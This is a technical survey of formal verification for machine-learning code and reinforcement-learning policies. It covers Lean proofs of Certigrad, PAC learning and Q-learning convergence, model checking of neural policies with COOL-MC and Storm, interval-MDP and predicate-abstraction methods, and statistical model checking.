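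Even the intended theorem establishes only that the prior stops mattering, as with the starting table in temporal-difference learning. If the sensor always reads 5 cm too long, both runs converge on the same wrong distance with a very small posterior variance, because that variance depends on the number of readings and not on their values. Readings split evenly between 50 and 150 cm would give the same variance as an equal number of readings that all agreed.

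PPV's example from reinforcement learning is a version of value iteration for continuous states. Sato and colleagues prove, following Asadi and others, that similar states get similar values. Let γ be the discount factor, let K_R limit how steeply the reward changes between states, and let K_T limit the factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states, using the Kantorovich distance for the random outcomes. The slope of the values is then at most K_R/(1 − γK_T), plus an error that shrinks with more rounds. For K_R = 1, K_T = 1 and γ = 0.9, the slope is at most 10 plus that error. The theorem requires γK_T to be below 1, so with the same γ it does not apply if K_T is 1.2. It also assumes that the program computes expected values exactly, whereas a reinforcement learner usually must estimate them from samples.

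### When there is no formula

Most Bayesian models have no simple formula for the posterior, so programs approximate it by sampling. In importance sampling, the program draws from a convenient distribution, such as the prior, and weights each sample to correct for the difference between that distribution and the target distribution. PPV includes a proof, based on a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis, that e^(L+t) samples are enough, where L measures how far apart the two distributions are and t is a safety margin. For L = 3 and t = 20, this is nearly ten billion samples, and even then the theorem can't guarantee that the chance of a large error is below about 16%. Importance sampling may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

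The program printed with this proof also contains a mistake. To update an average with the i-th sample, the program should add i − 1 times the old average to the new value and divide by i. Instead, it multiplies the new value by i − 1. After 100 samples, the last one has 99% of the weight, so the result never converges. Swapping the two terms fixes the program, and a simpler sampling program elsewhere in the paper has them in the right order. Sato and colleagues wrote their derivation for human readers and reasoned about the average that the program was supposed to compute. The theorem is false for the program as printed, so a sound proof assistant could not have accepted a proof of it.

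## Learning algorithms proved correct in proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean uses one formal language for the program, the theorem about it and the proof. The user builds the proof with commands called tactics, which replace the current goal with simpler ones. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so nobody has to trust the user or the tactics. A proof assistant would have exposed the error in Sato and colleagues' sampling program.

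Caesar and PRISM are more automated than proof assistants. The user supplies a program and a property, sometimes with an invariant, and the tool carries out the analysis, but only for questions that fit its input language. A proof assistant can express almost any mathematics, including the limits, integrals and infinite runs of learning theory. Writing the proof is laborious, though AI systems have begun to do some of the work.

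*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) demonstrates the process on softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer codes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). The tactics reduce the correctness claim to the goal 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false and therefore unprovable. The right-hand side is the true derivative, so the failed proof also shows the correct formula. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error, since both sides equal 1/2 there.

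### Certigrad: gradients that are right on average

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training machine-learning models. They wanted an alternative to testing, which easily misses errors in learning code, as Aiken had argued. In Theano, a library then almost a decade old, one model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. Theano's developers concluded only after various experiments that the likely cause was an implementation error, and they had still not found the error.

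Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs, in which each node is an operation, possibly a random draw. The loss is the expected value of the sum of the final nodes, and training needs its gradient. Averaging over all possible draws would take too long, so the program estimates the gradient from one set of draws. Certigrad's main theorem is that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient.

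For example, suppose a graph draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is x². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. We can estimate the gradient by writing x as θ + z, where z has mean 0, and returning the derivative 2(θ + z), or by returning x²(x − θ). Both estimates average 2θ, but at θ = 1 the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 30. An unbiased estimate can therefore be too noisy to train with. Selsam and colleagues also proved that Certigrad can rewrite a graph to draw z instead of x without changing the expected loss.

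They started the proof with a placeholder program that always returned zero, and worked out what each part should return from the goals they could not prove. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and tried to prove it equivalent to the slow one. The attempted proof exposed two errors in the new code, one conceptual and one syntactic, even though the code was short and simple.

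The theorem also needed more conditions than they had written down. For instance, some of the nodes must be differentiable whatever the random draws. To save work, they had assumed standard facts about real numbers and integrals as axioms instead of proving them, and had left out preconditions such as the existence of an integral. A single false axiom can make anything provable. For example, the axiom x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not 0, lets one prove that 0 = 1. Repairing the axioms added two more conditions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

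Certigrad's developers tested it by training a small variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into random codes and reconstructs them, on pictures of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Certigrad was nearly as fast because most of the running time goes into multiplying matrices, which it did with Eigen, an unverified library. The proof therefore rules out mistakes in the algebra and logic of the gradient computation, but assumes that Eigen, floating-point rounding and the pseudo-random generator introduce no serious errors.

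### How many examples a threshold needs

Tassarotti, Tristan and Vajjha used Lean to prove a guarantee about a learner's accuracy on new data. The learner produces decision stumps, which are classifiers that compare one number with a threshold. The three later presented the proof as a case study in a paper with Wick and Banerjee.

Suppose a robot can cross door sills up to some unknown height t. The learner's training examples are sill heights, each labeled with whether the robot got across. The learner returns the height of the highest sill the robot has crossed, or 0 if it has crossed none.

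A class of classifiers is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if there is an algorithm such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, training it on some number n of independent examples gives an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n must work for every distribution of the data and every true classifier in the class, since the algorithm is given neither.

For the robot, n is easy to find. The learned threshold h is never above t, so the learner errs only on sills higher than h and no higher than t. Choose s so that a random sill has a height between s and t with probability ε. (If the sills up to t have a smaller total probability than ε, the error is below ε anyway.) Once one training example falls in that interval, h is at least s and the error is at most ε. All n examples miss the interval with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This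 is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, 300 examples are enough. The same arithmetic gives the three million test runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million crash rate.

This derivation has a gap, because there may be no such s. Suppose t is 5 cm, half of all sills are exactly 3 cm high and the rest are 10 cm. As s moves down from 5, the probability of the interval stays at 0 until it jumps to 0.5 at s = 3, so it is never 0.1. This can happen with any data on a computer, which stores heights to a limited number of digits. We can repair the proof by taking the largest s for which the interval, including s itself, has probability at least ε. The examples then miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, as before. The part of the interval strictly above s has probability at most ε, so the bound on the error also holds.

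Proofs on paper also often skip showing that the probabilities they use exist. For real-valued data, the usual probability distributions can assign consistent probabilities only to certain sets of outcomes, called measurable sets, so a proof must show that the set of training samples that lead to a good threshold is measurable. Lean requires this step. Wick and Banerjee report that formalising the proof revealed errors and many omitted details in several published accounts.

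Rounding is harmless here because the learner only compares and copies numbers. A much bigger risk is the assumption that every label is correct. If the training data wrongly record that the robot crossed a 9 cm sill, the learner returns at least 9 cm, however many correct examples it has.

Wick and Banerjee also describe a proof by Bagnall and Stewart, in the proof assistant Coq, that bounds the error of neural networks whose weights have limited precision. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. Showing with 95% confidence that a network's true error rate is at most one percentage point above its measured rate requires about 15,000 test examples that were not used in training. Using the training examples instead requires a bound that holds for every possible network, which takes about 28 billion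 examples for networks with a million eight-bit weights. A separate test set is therefore the better choice for large networks, although the guarantee then covers only the network tested and not the algorithm that trained it.

### Taking the randomness out of the program

The stump learner makes no random draws, so all the randomness is in the data. Tassarotti and his colleagues could therefore prove facts such as "if an example lies between s and t, then h is at least s" without probability theory, and calculate the probability of such an example separately. Because this worked well, Wick and Banerjee's team automated the separation for programs that do make random draws, and called their method reparameterisation.

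Their translator turns such a program into an ordinary function whose inputs include numbers drawn beforehand, uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, "set X to 1 with probability θ" becomes "set X to 1 if u is at most θ", where u is one of those numbers. The probability of an outcome is then the probability of the set of inputs that produce it. Earlier work represented a random program as nested integrals, which Lean cannot simplify by running the program. The translator also combines proofs that the function's parts are measurable into a proof that the whole function is.

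The team applied it to a statistical model of hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a protected group's selection rate can count as evidence of discrimination if it is below 4/5 of the majority's rate. The model draws the majority's rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the minority's rate φ uniformly between 0.8θ and 1. It then generates a selection decision for one applicant from each group.

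The proof that the model satisfies the rule uses an imaginary applicant whose chance of selection is exactly 0.8θ and who shares the minority applicant's random number u. Since φ is at least 0.8θ, every u that selects the imaginary applicant also selects the minority applicant. This is a coupling, like the shared training examples in the proof about gradient descent. In this small model we can also calculate directly that the chance of selection is 0.7 for the minority applicant and 0.5 for the majority applicant. The theorem is about the model, which statisticians could compare with real hiring data, and does not show that any actual employer is fair.

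Reparameterisation is less suitable for long programs with complicated loops. For gradient descent, Wick and Banerjee suggest using it only for the gradient computation inside the loop.

Their project needed about 2,500 lines of basic probability theory, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had none at the time. Formal proofs also need maintenance. The code for the stump proof, *stump learnable*, works only with Lean 3.4.2, while newer projects use Lean 4.

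### Q-learning with shrinking steps

The relational proof for TD(0) showed that the starting values stop mattering, but not that the estimates approach the right answer. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean 4 that two related algorithms converge. Published proofs in this area are sometimes flawed. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper that needed an erratum because a major result was wrong, and a standard textbook whose first edition had a major gap that was fixed in the second.

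One of the algorithms, Q-learning, looks for the best policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the program changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + αₜ · (r + γ · M − Q(s, a)),

where M is the largest entry for s′. Once the table is correct, choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal policy.

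Zhang's theorem is that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- The agent follows a fixed policy while it learns.
- Under that policy, the agent can get from any state–action pair to any other, and its visits do not follow a fixed cycle.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

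If the policy never sends the vacuum cleaner under the sofa, the theorem does not apply, because the data contain nothing about that route. Older proofs often used a separate step size for each entry, based on how many times it had been visited. Practitioners rarely do this, so Zhang proved the harder version with a single sequence of step sizes.

The other algorithm, linear TD, evaluates a given policy by estimating each state's value as a weighted sum of the state's features. Zhang proved that the weights converge under similar conditions, provided no feature is a linear combination of the others. But the estimates may not converge to the true values. Suppose two states have rewards of 2 and 0, the next state is equally likely to be either one, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 11 and 9. If the only feature is the constant 1, both states must get the same estimate, which converges to 10.

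### Why the error disappears

The same example shows how the proof works. Let w be the single weight and d = w − 10 its error. A step changes w by α(r − 0.1w), where r is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the new error is (1 − 0.1α)d plus or minus α. The average of its square is

(1 − 0.1α)²d² + α² ≤ (1 − 0.1α)d² + α².

The factor 1 − 0.1α reduces the squared error, and α² is the noise the step adds. With a constant α, these two effects eventually balance, which is why the estimates in the TD(0) example never settled. If α shrinks, the noise shrinks faster than the correction.

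The Robbins–Siegmund theorem, published in 1971, turns this into a proof. In the special case Zhang formalised, a non-negative random quantity zₙ tends to 0 with probability 1 if its expected next value, given the past, is at most (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + C·Tₙ². The numbers Tₙ must be positive and have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. In the example, zₙ is the squared error, Tₙ is 0.1α and C is 100.

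To see why, we can add all the noise still to come, C(Tₙ² + Tₙ₊₁² + …), to zₙ, much as the invariant for gradient descent included the step sizes still to come. The total never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, and a non-negative supermartingale converges with probability 1. The future noise tends to 0, so zₙ must converge too. Each step also lowers the total by at least Tₙzₙ on average, and these reductions can't add up to more than the starting total. If zₙ converged to a positive value, they would add up to infinity, so the limit must be 0.

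If the steps shrink too quickly, the learner never reaches its target. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, and in the example at least 90% of the initial error would remain on average.

Step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν meet both requirements on the sums when ν is above 1/2 and at most 1. Zhang's range is narrower because an agent's next state usually depends on its current one, so the noise in a single step does not average out. Zhang therefore groups the steps into blocks. Within each block, the agent's state gradually becomes almost independent of its state at the start, and the remaining bias is small enough for the theorem. This argument requires ν above 2/3. For independent samples, Zhang proved convergence for every sequence of step sizes that meets both requirements.

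Q-learning also needs a different measure of error, because its average update reduces the largest error in the table but not necessarily the sum of squared errors. The largest error is not a smooth function, so Zhang replaced it with a smooth approximation, the p-norm, which gets closer to the largest error as p increases. If the policy visits 100 state–action pairs equally often and γ = 0.9, p must exceed about 4,600 for the argument to work. Such a large p does not weaken a theorem about limits, but the theorem does not give a number of steps after which the table is good enough to use.

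It also does not cover constant step sizes, neural networks or policies that change as the agent learns. Zhang expects that the framework would need major changes to handle changing policies.

### Language models as proof writers

Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project in three months of part-time work. He used Gemini and ChatGPT to learn Lean, find relevant results in Mathlib and prove some small lemmas. Steps that look trivial on paper could still take a long time. One formula for the expected update, given the past, took roughly 1,000 lines, about a tenth of the project.

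In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not have done this alone. They were good mainly at proving statements already written in Lean, and less reliable at translating a theorem into Lean or designing a framework. Gauss, an AI agent that had formalised the strong prime number theorem, still relied on an 83-page plan written by people.

That judgement may already be out of date, but others have used a similar division of labour. For *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the detailed proofs. The resulting Lean library of statistical learning theory goes far beyond stumps and includes error rates for least-squares regression. As with the stumps, the work exposed unstated assumptions in textbooks.

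The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so a mistake by an AI system in the middle of a proof is not dangerous. People still have to check the theorem statement and any extra axioms. *Comparator*, a tool from the Lean community, helps judge whether a submitted proof can be trusted. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026), a paper on measurability in general PAC theory, used Comparator and described it as the community's strictest standard for proofs developed with AI assistance.

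Some new results come with a formal proof, though it may not cover the whole paper. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) has Lean proofs of its main bounds, but not of an extension added later. The Lean proof of its lower bound assumes a lemma, except in one small case that the kernel checks directly.

### Training code that runs

The proofs about stumps and Q-learning concern algorithms on exact real numbers, but training code has to compute gradients in floating-point arithmetic, usually on graphics processors. Certigrad had to rely on unproved rules for differentiating functions such as exp and log, but Mathlib now contains proofs of them. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a command that combines these proofs automatically. For log(3/x), it finds the derivative −1/x, the condition that x is not 0, and a proof that Lean's kernel checks.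 It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, in a median of 0.18 seconds, but it works only for functions of one variable, and the loss of a neural network depends on all its weights.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with whole networks. Users can write and train a model in Lean, in a style much like that of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. TorchLean can translate supported programs into a computation graph, which it uses both to run the model and to prove things about it. This avoids the common problem of verifying an exported copy of a network that differs subtly from the one in use. The dimensions of each array are part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes.

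George and colleagues proved that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, returns the exact derivative for any computation graph, provided the rule for each operation is correct. Unlike Certigrad's theorem, theirs does not cover random draws inside the graph. It also needs extra conditions for functions with a kink, such as max(0, x), which has no derivative at 0.

The theorem assumes real numbers, but TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that its core operations give the correctly rounded result as long as no number overflows or becomes invalid. The proofs do not cover the code for graphics processors. That code may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding, so its agreement with the formal model is an explicit assumption in TorchLean.

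The floating-point model runs very slowly. In one stage of a procedure for training a neural controller, TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds and ordinary Python code about 0.015 seconds, a difference of roughly 80,000 times.

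## Model checking a trained neural-network policy

Correct training code does not guarantee a safe policy, so the finished policy also needs checking. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that examine a single decision from methods that follow a policy over many steps.

A single-decision check covers a set of inputs. For example, it can require that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never choose "forward", even if each distance reading is slightly wrong. Standard verification tools for neural networks can prove this without a model of the environment, and they are the most mature tools in the field. But a robot can pass every such check and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run. To calculate the probability of a crash, a tool has to analyze the policy and its environment together.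 Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step, though the table leaves out several that use probabilistic model checking. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

### When the states can be listed

The easiest case is an environment with a finite number of states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's input language. COOL-MC runs the network on the initial state, looks up the chosen action in the MDP and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the induced chain, which Storm checks like any other Markov chain.

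COOL-MC needs only the network's output, so it works with any architecture and takes the policy exactly as it is. The number of reachable states matters much more than the number of weights. Gross and colleagues ran these examples on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | What Storm computed | Result | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
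| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | probability of falling into the water | 0.18 | 0.25 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | probability of running out of fuel | 0 | 4.8 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | probability of a loss | 0 | 0.3 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | expected time to a collision | 470.7 | 52 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | expected time to a collision | failed | 110 min |

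The taxi's policy visits only a small part of the MDP, so the chain is about 34 times smaller. In collision avoidance, by contrast, the chain still contains all 100³ combinations of positions, because the agent and two obstacles can each occupy any of 100 squares. Fixing the policy reduces the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for Storm to solve the chain, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. But state explosion remains a problem, since a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by another 100.

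The calculation also depends on the PRISM model. Users can train the policy in a separate simulator, and COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the simulator and the model. If the two differ, Storm's result is correct for an environment in which the policy never trained. Users can avoid this mismatch by using COOL-MC to turn the PRISM model into the training environment, but the model may still differ from the real world.

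*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses the tool to study which information a treatment policy relies on. The patient model has only hundreds of states, so PRISM or Storm could analyse the full MDP directly. COOL-MC also lets researchers remove one input feature from the policy and recompute the survival probability. One feature mattered more than any other, and a separate test ranked it most important in 93.4% of states.

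When a policy chooses its actions at random, the chain has to include every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) takes this approach and contrasts it with a shortcut that considers only the most likely action in each state.

The shortcut can hide a violation. Suppose the vacuum cleaner goes the long way with probability 0.7 and under the sofa with probability 0.3 each time it chooses. Its probability p of ever jamming satisfies

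p = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (0.02 + 0.38p),

which gives p = 6.0%. If we check only the likeliest action, we get the earlier 3.2% and wrongly conclude that the policy meets its 5% limit.

### Comparing a network with the best policy

For a small MDP, Storm can also compute the highest probability that any policy can achieve. On the frozen lake, where the ice often makes the agent slip sideways, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822. The network in the table falls into the water with probability 0.18, so it is about as good as possible. This comparison shows that the risk comes from the ice rather than the network.

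Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used the same comparison to judge networks that had never been trained. A language model received the PRISM code, the property and a description of the task, and wrote out all the network's weights as numbers. This is possible because simple rules translate directly into weights. If f is a whole number, for instance, then

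max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4)

equals 1 when f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Two units of a network can therefore test whether a taxi has at least four units of fuel, and later units can combine several such tests.

Gross tried two language models on three environments, with three runs for each combination. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability (within 0.0001, a tolerance for Storm's numerical error) before the language models received any of Storm's results or any list of optimal actions. The environments were small and publicly available, so the language models' training data may have included them or similar policies. The largest network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, but 40 of the language models' 95 answers in the main experiments contained a weight matrix with the wrong number of rows or a network with the wrong number of layers. An automatic check sent faulty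 answers back to the language model for correction before Storm ran, so some of the 18 networks were not first attempts.

The experiments also show why a high score on individual decisions is not enough. Some networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the taxi's states, yet completed both jobs with probability 1 because their mistakes did not affect the outcome from the starting state. In another experiment, the taxi had to complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel:

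P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ].

One network met this requirement although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the individual mistakes, which raised that figure to 98.4%. But the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0 because a few actions on the taxi's route were wrong. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one attempt.

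Gross also checked the six taxi networks on a version with three jobs. Four still succeeded with probability 1, while the other two never completed the third job. The original property required nothing after the second job, so proving it could not have revealed the failure.

When the network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Storm's result therefore covers the network together with this rule, and a real controller would have to follow the same rule for the result to apply.

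### Regions instead of states

A robot that measures positions and speeds as real numbers has infinitely many states. Rounding the measurements doesn't help much. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) tried listing every reachable state to three decimal places and found it prohibitively slow beyond six time steps.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group the states into regions. For each region, they calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the policy chooses each action. The regions become the states of an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities may take any values within given intervals as long as they add up to 1.

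Suppose that throughout some region, a policy chooses an unsafe action with probability between 0.2 and 0.3. Its only other action is safe and leads back into the same region. The probability of avoiding the unsafe action twice is between 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the probability of taking it within two steps is between 0.36 and 0.51.

We can narrow this range by splitting the region. Suppose the probability of the unsafe action is between 0.2 and 0.25 in the left half and between 0.25 and 0.3 in the right half, and that the safe action always leads to the left half. The upper bound for two steps is then 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 starting from the left half and 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475 starting from the right. The bound for the whole region falls from 0.51 to 0.475, although the policy has not changed. If the safe action could keep the system in the right half, the bound there would stay at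 0.51, and we would have to split further.

The width of the intervals matters more over long runs. If an unsafe action has probability between 0.001 and 0.01 at each step, the probability of taking it within 100 steps is between 9.5% and 63%. A useful bound over many steps therefore requires very narrow intervals, which means many regions.

### Bounding the network

Bacci and Parker bound a network's output over a whole region of states, which testing a few states cannot do. They use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method for linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit computes max(0, x), which is linear once we know whether x is positive, so one variable per unit, equal to 0 or 1, represents the two cases. The solver then finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give each action in the region.

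The policy turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Combining an action's highest possible score with the lowest possible scores of the other actions gives an upper bound on its probability. In the example, if the safe action's score is always 0 and the unsafe action's score is between −1.39 and −0.85, the unsafe action's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.3.

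The paper's printed formula uses 1 minus the other actions' lowest scores instead. This is presumably a misprint, but it would make the method unsound. In the example, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.14 for a probability that can reach 0.3.

Bacci and Parker prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the highest failure probability in the interval MDP is at least the policy's true failure probability. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. From any state in a region, the policy's action probabilities lie within the intervals, and each action leads to a state inside the corresponding next region. The interval MDP can therefore reproduce the step, and by the induction hypothesis its bound for the remaining steps is at least the true failure probability.

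The published proof in Bacci and Parker (2022) has a small gap here. It uses the upper end of every interval at once, but in the example these are 0.3 for the unsafe action and 0.8 for the safe one, which add up to 1.1 and so cannot both be the policy's probabilities. Using the policy's actual probabilities, as above, closes the gap, so the theorem still holds.

The method guarantees only an upper bound. It treats a region as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, and the regions may include states that the policy never reaches. A high bound can therefore mean that the policy is dangerous or just that the regions are too coarse.

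To choose where to split a region, the program samples 1,000 of its states and looks for a cut that separates those with high action probabilities from those with low ones. It repeats this until every interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. An unlucky sample may lead to a poor cut and slow the program down, but it cannot make the bound wrong, because the optimiser still covers every state in each part.

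### Twenty steps, seven steps, six steps

Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. One hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing, another controls a car's speed behind a second car, and the third balances a pendulum. The environments themselves were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policies. These are the lowest bounds they obtained:

| Benchmark | Steps covered | Upper bound on failure | Regions | Time |
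|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small range of starts | 20 | 0 | 411 | 1 min |
| Ball, large range of starts | 20 | 0 | 6,273 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 16,695 | 69 min |

The number of steps was typically the largest that could be checked within three hours. Most of the time went into building the regions rather than solving the interval MDP.

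The shape of the regions greatly affected the bounds. For the ball with the large range of starts, the analysis with octagonal regions proved that failure was impossible within 20 steps. With rectangular regions and the same precision setting, it gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, which on its own might have led a reader to reject a safe policy. For cruise control, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings.

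Seven steps is also a very short time for a car. In one possible starting state, the car is travelling at 32 metres per second, only 3 metres behind a car travelling at 28. Even if the policy brakes constantly at its limit of 1 metre per second squared, the cars collide after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 applies to every starting state, so the seven steps must end before then. The guarantee is correct, but from this starting state a crash soon after the seven steps is unavoidable.

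### Refining a model and refining a program

Abstraction refinement splits regions to make the model of the policy more precise, but leaves the policy itself unchanged. Program refinement, in McIver and Morgan's sense, replaces a program with one that guarantees at least as much as the original.

The two ideas are related, though. In the small example, the region's model leaves a free choice of any probability between 0.2 and 0.3 for the unsafe action. McIver and Morgan specified an imperfect coin in the same way. The actual policy refines the region's model just as a real coin refines their specification. Each split removes some of the free choice, so the new model refines the old one, and the policy refines both. A guarantee proved for the coarse model therefore still holds after a split, and the finer model may give a better one.

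Retraining the network is different because it changes the policy. The old intervals may no longer contain the new action probabilities, so the engineers have to recalculate the intervals.

### Using false alarms to choose the groups

Bacci and Parker split every region until its intervals are narrow enough, even where the extra precision makes no difference to safety. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, instead start with a very coarse model and refine it only when it gives a false alarm. Their method applies to deterministic policies whose actions have random outcomes. The environment may also be nondeterministic, in which case they assume the choices that are worst for safety.

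Predicate abstraction groups states by the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a taxi, the predicates "fuel is at least 4" and "a passenger is on board" would produce four groups. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with one predicate, whether the state is unsafe.
2. Work out how the policy can move between groups. An SMT solver searches each group for a state in which the network chooses a given action and the action leads to given groups.
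3. Compute the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe group. If it is within the permitted limit, the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, collect paths to an unsafe group until their total probability exceeds the limit, and check whether the real system can follow them. If it can, the policy is unsafe.
5. If the real system cannot follow them, add predicates that rule out the false alarm, and return to step 2.

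A false alarm can occur because a path is impossible in the environment or requires an action that the network would not choose. A third cause, which arises only with probabilities, is that the coarse model can combine paths from different starting states. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.15, and two starting states in the same group each lead to failure with probability 0.1, along different paths. The coarse model may add these probabilities to get 0.2, although neither state exceeds the limit. Adding a predicate that separates the two states fixes this.

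The variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the number of states is finite. In the worst case the procedure puts every state in its own group, so in principle it always finishes. Its guarantees cover runs of any length, unlike those of Bacci and Parker. Repeating the procedure with different limits can give both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case failure probability.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, with 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. In half of them, the program narrowed the range to 0.05 or less. These are some of the results for a task in which a policy moves blocks, some of which may fall onto the table, and fails if too many end up there:

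| Blocks | Units per hidden layer | Bounds on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |

The lowest upper bound on the failure probability across all 32 cases was 0.19. In ten of the 16 completed cases, the policy failed with probability at least 0.95 in the worst case. The method is therefore better tested at exposing bad policies than at certifying good ones. For a task in which a truck may drop packages, the method established only that the failure probability was between 0.1 and 1.

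Checking the possible false alarms often took most of the time. In eight cases the program collected more than 10,000 paths before their total probability was high enough to examine. This was a particular problem for policies restricted to the actions available in each state, because that restriction makes verification harder even though it makes learning easier.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues wrote the policies directly into the input languages of five ordinary probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM, so the tools had to treat the network's internal arithmetic as part of the system. Storm solved one of the 32 cases, a task with six blocks and a network with 16 units per layer, and the other tools solved none. Storm took 180 seconds on that case, while the new method took less than 80.

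This result does not contradict the COOL-MC experiments. COOL-MC keeps the network outside the model and needs only its final choice in each state. But it has to visit every reachable state one at a time, whereas predicate abstraction can handle groups of states, and many possible starting states, at once.

### Estimating the probability from simulations

If even the abstraction becomes too large, statistical model checking can estimate the failure probability from simulated runs. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that it easily handles models with billions of states, because its memory use doesn't depend on the number of states.

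The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states either. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at most

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. (The earlier figure of 15,000 test examples was lower because it limited the error in only one direction.) The same number is enough for the vacuum cleaner's single hall and for a grid with millions of states, though each run may take longer on the grid.

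The 95% confidence level means that if we repeated all 18,445 runs many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. Any particular interval might still be wrong, so the result is not a proof.

Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million. An error of 0.01 is also too large for rare failures, since a tester could not tell a crash rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 million runs. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long periods among the open problems of policy verification, because such failures are difficult for worst-case methods too.

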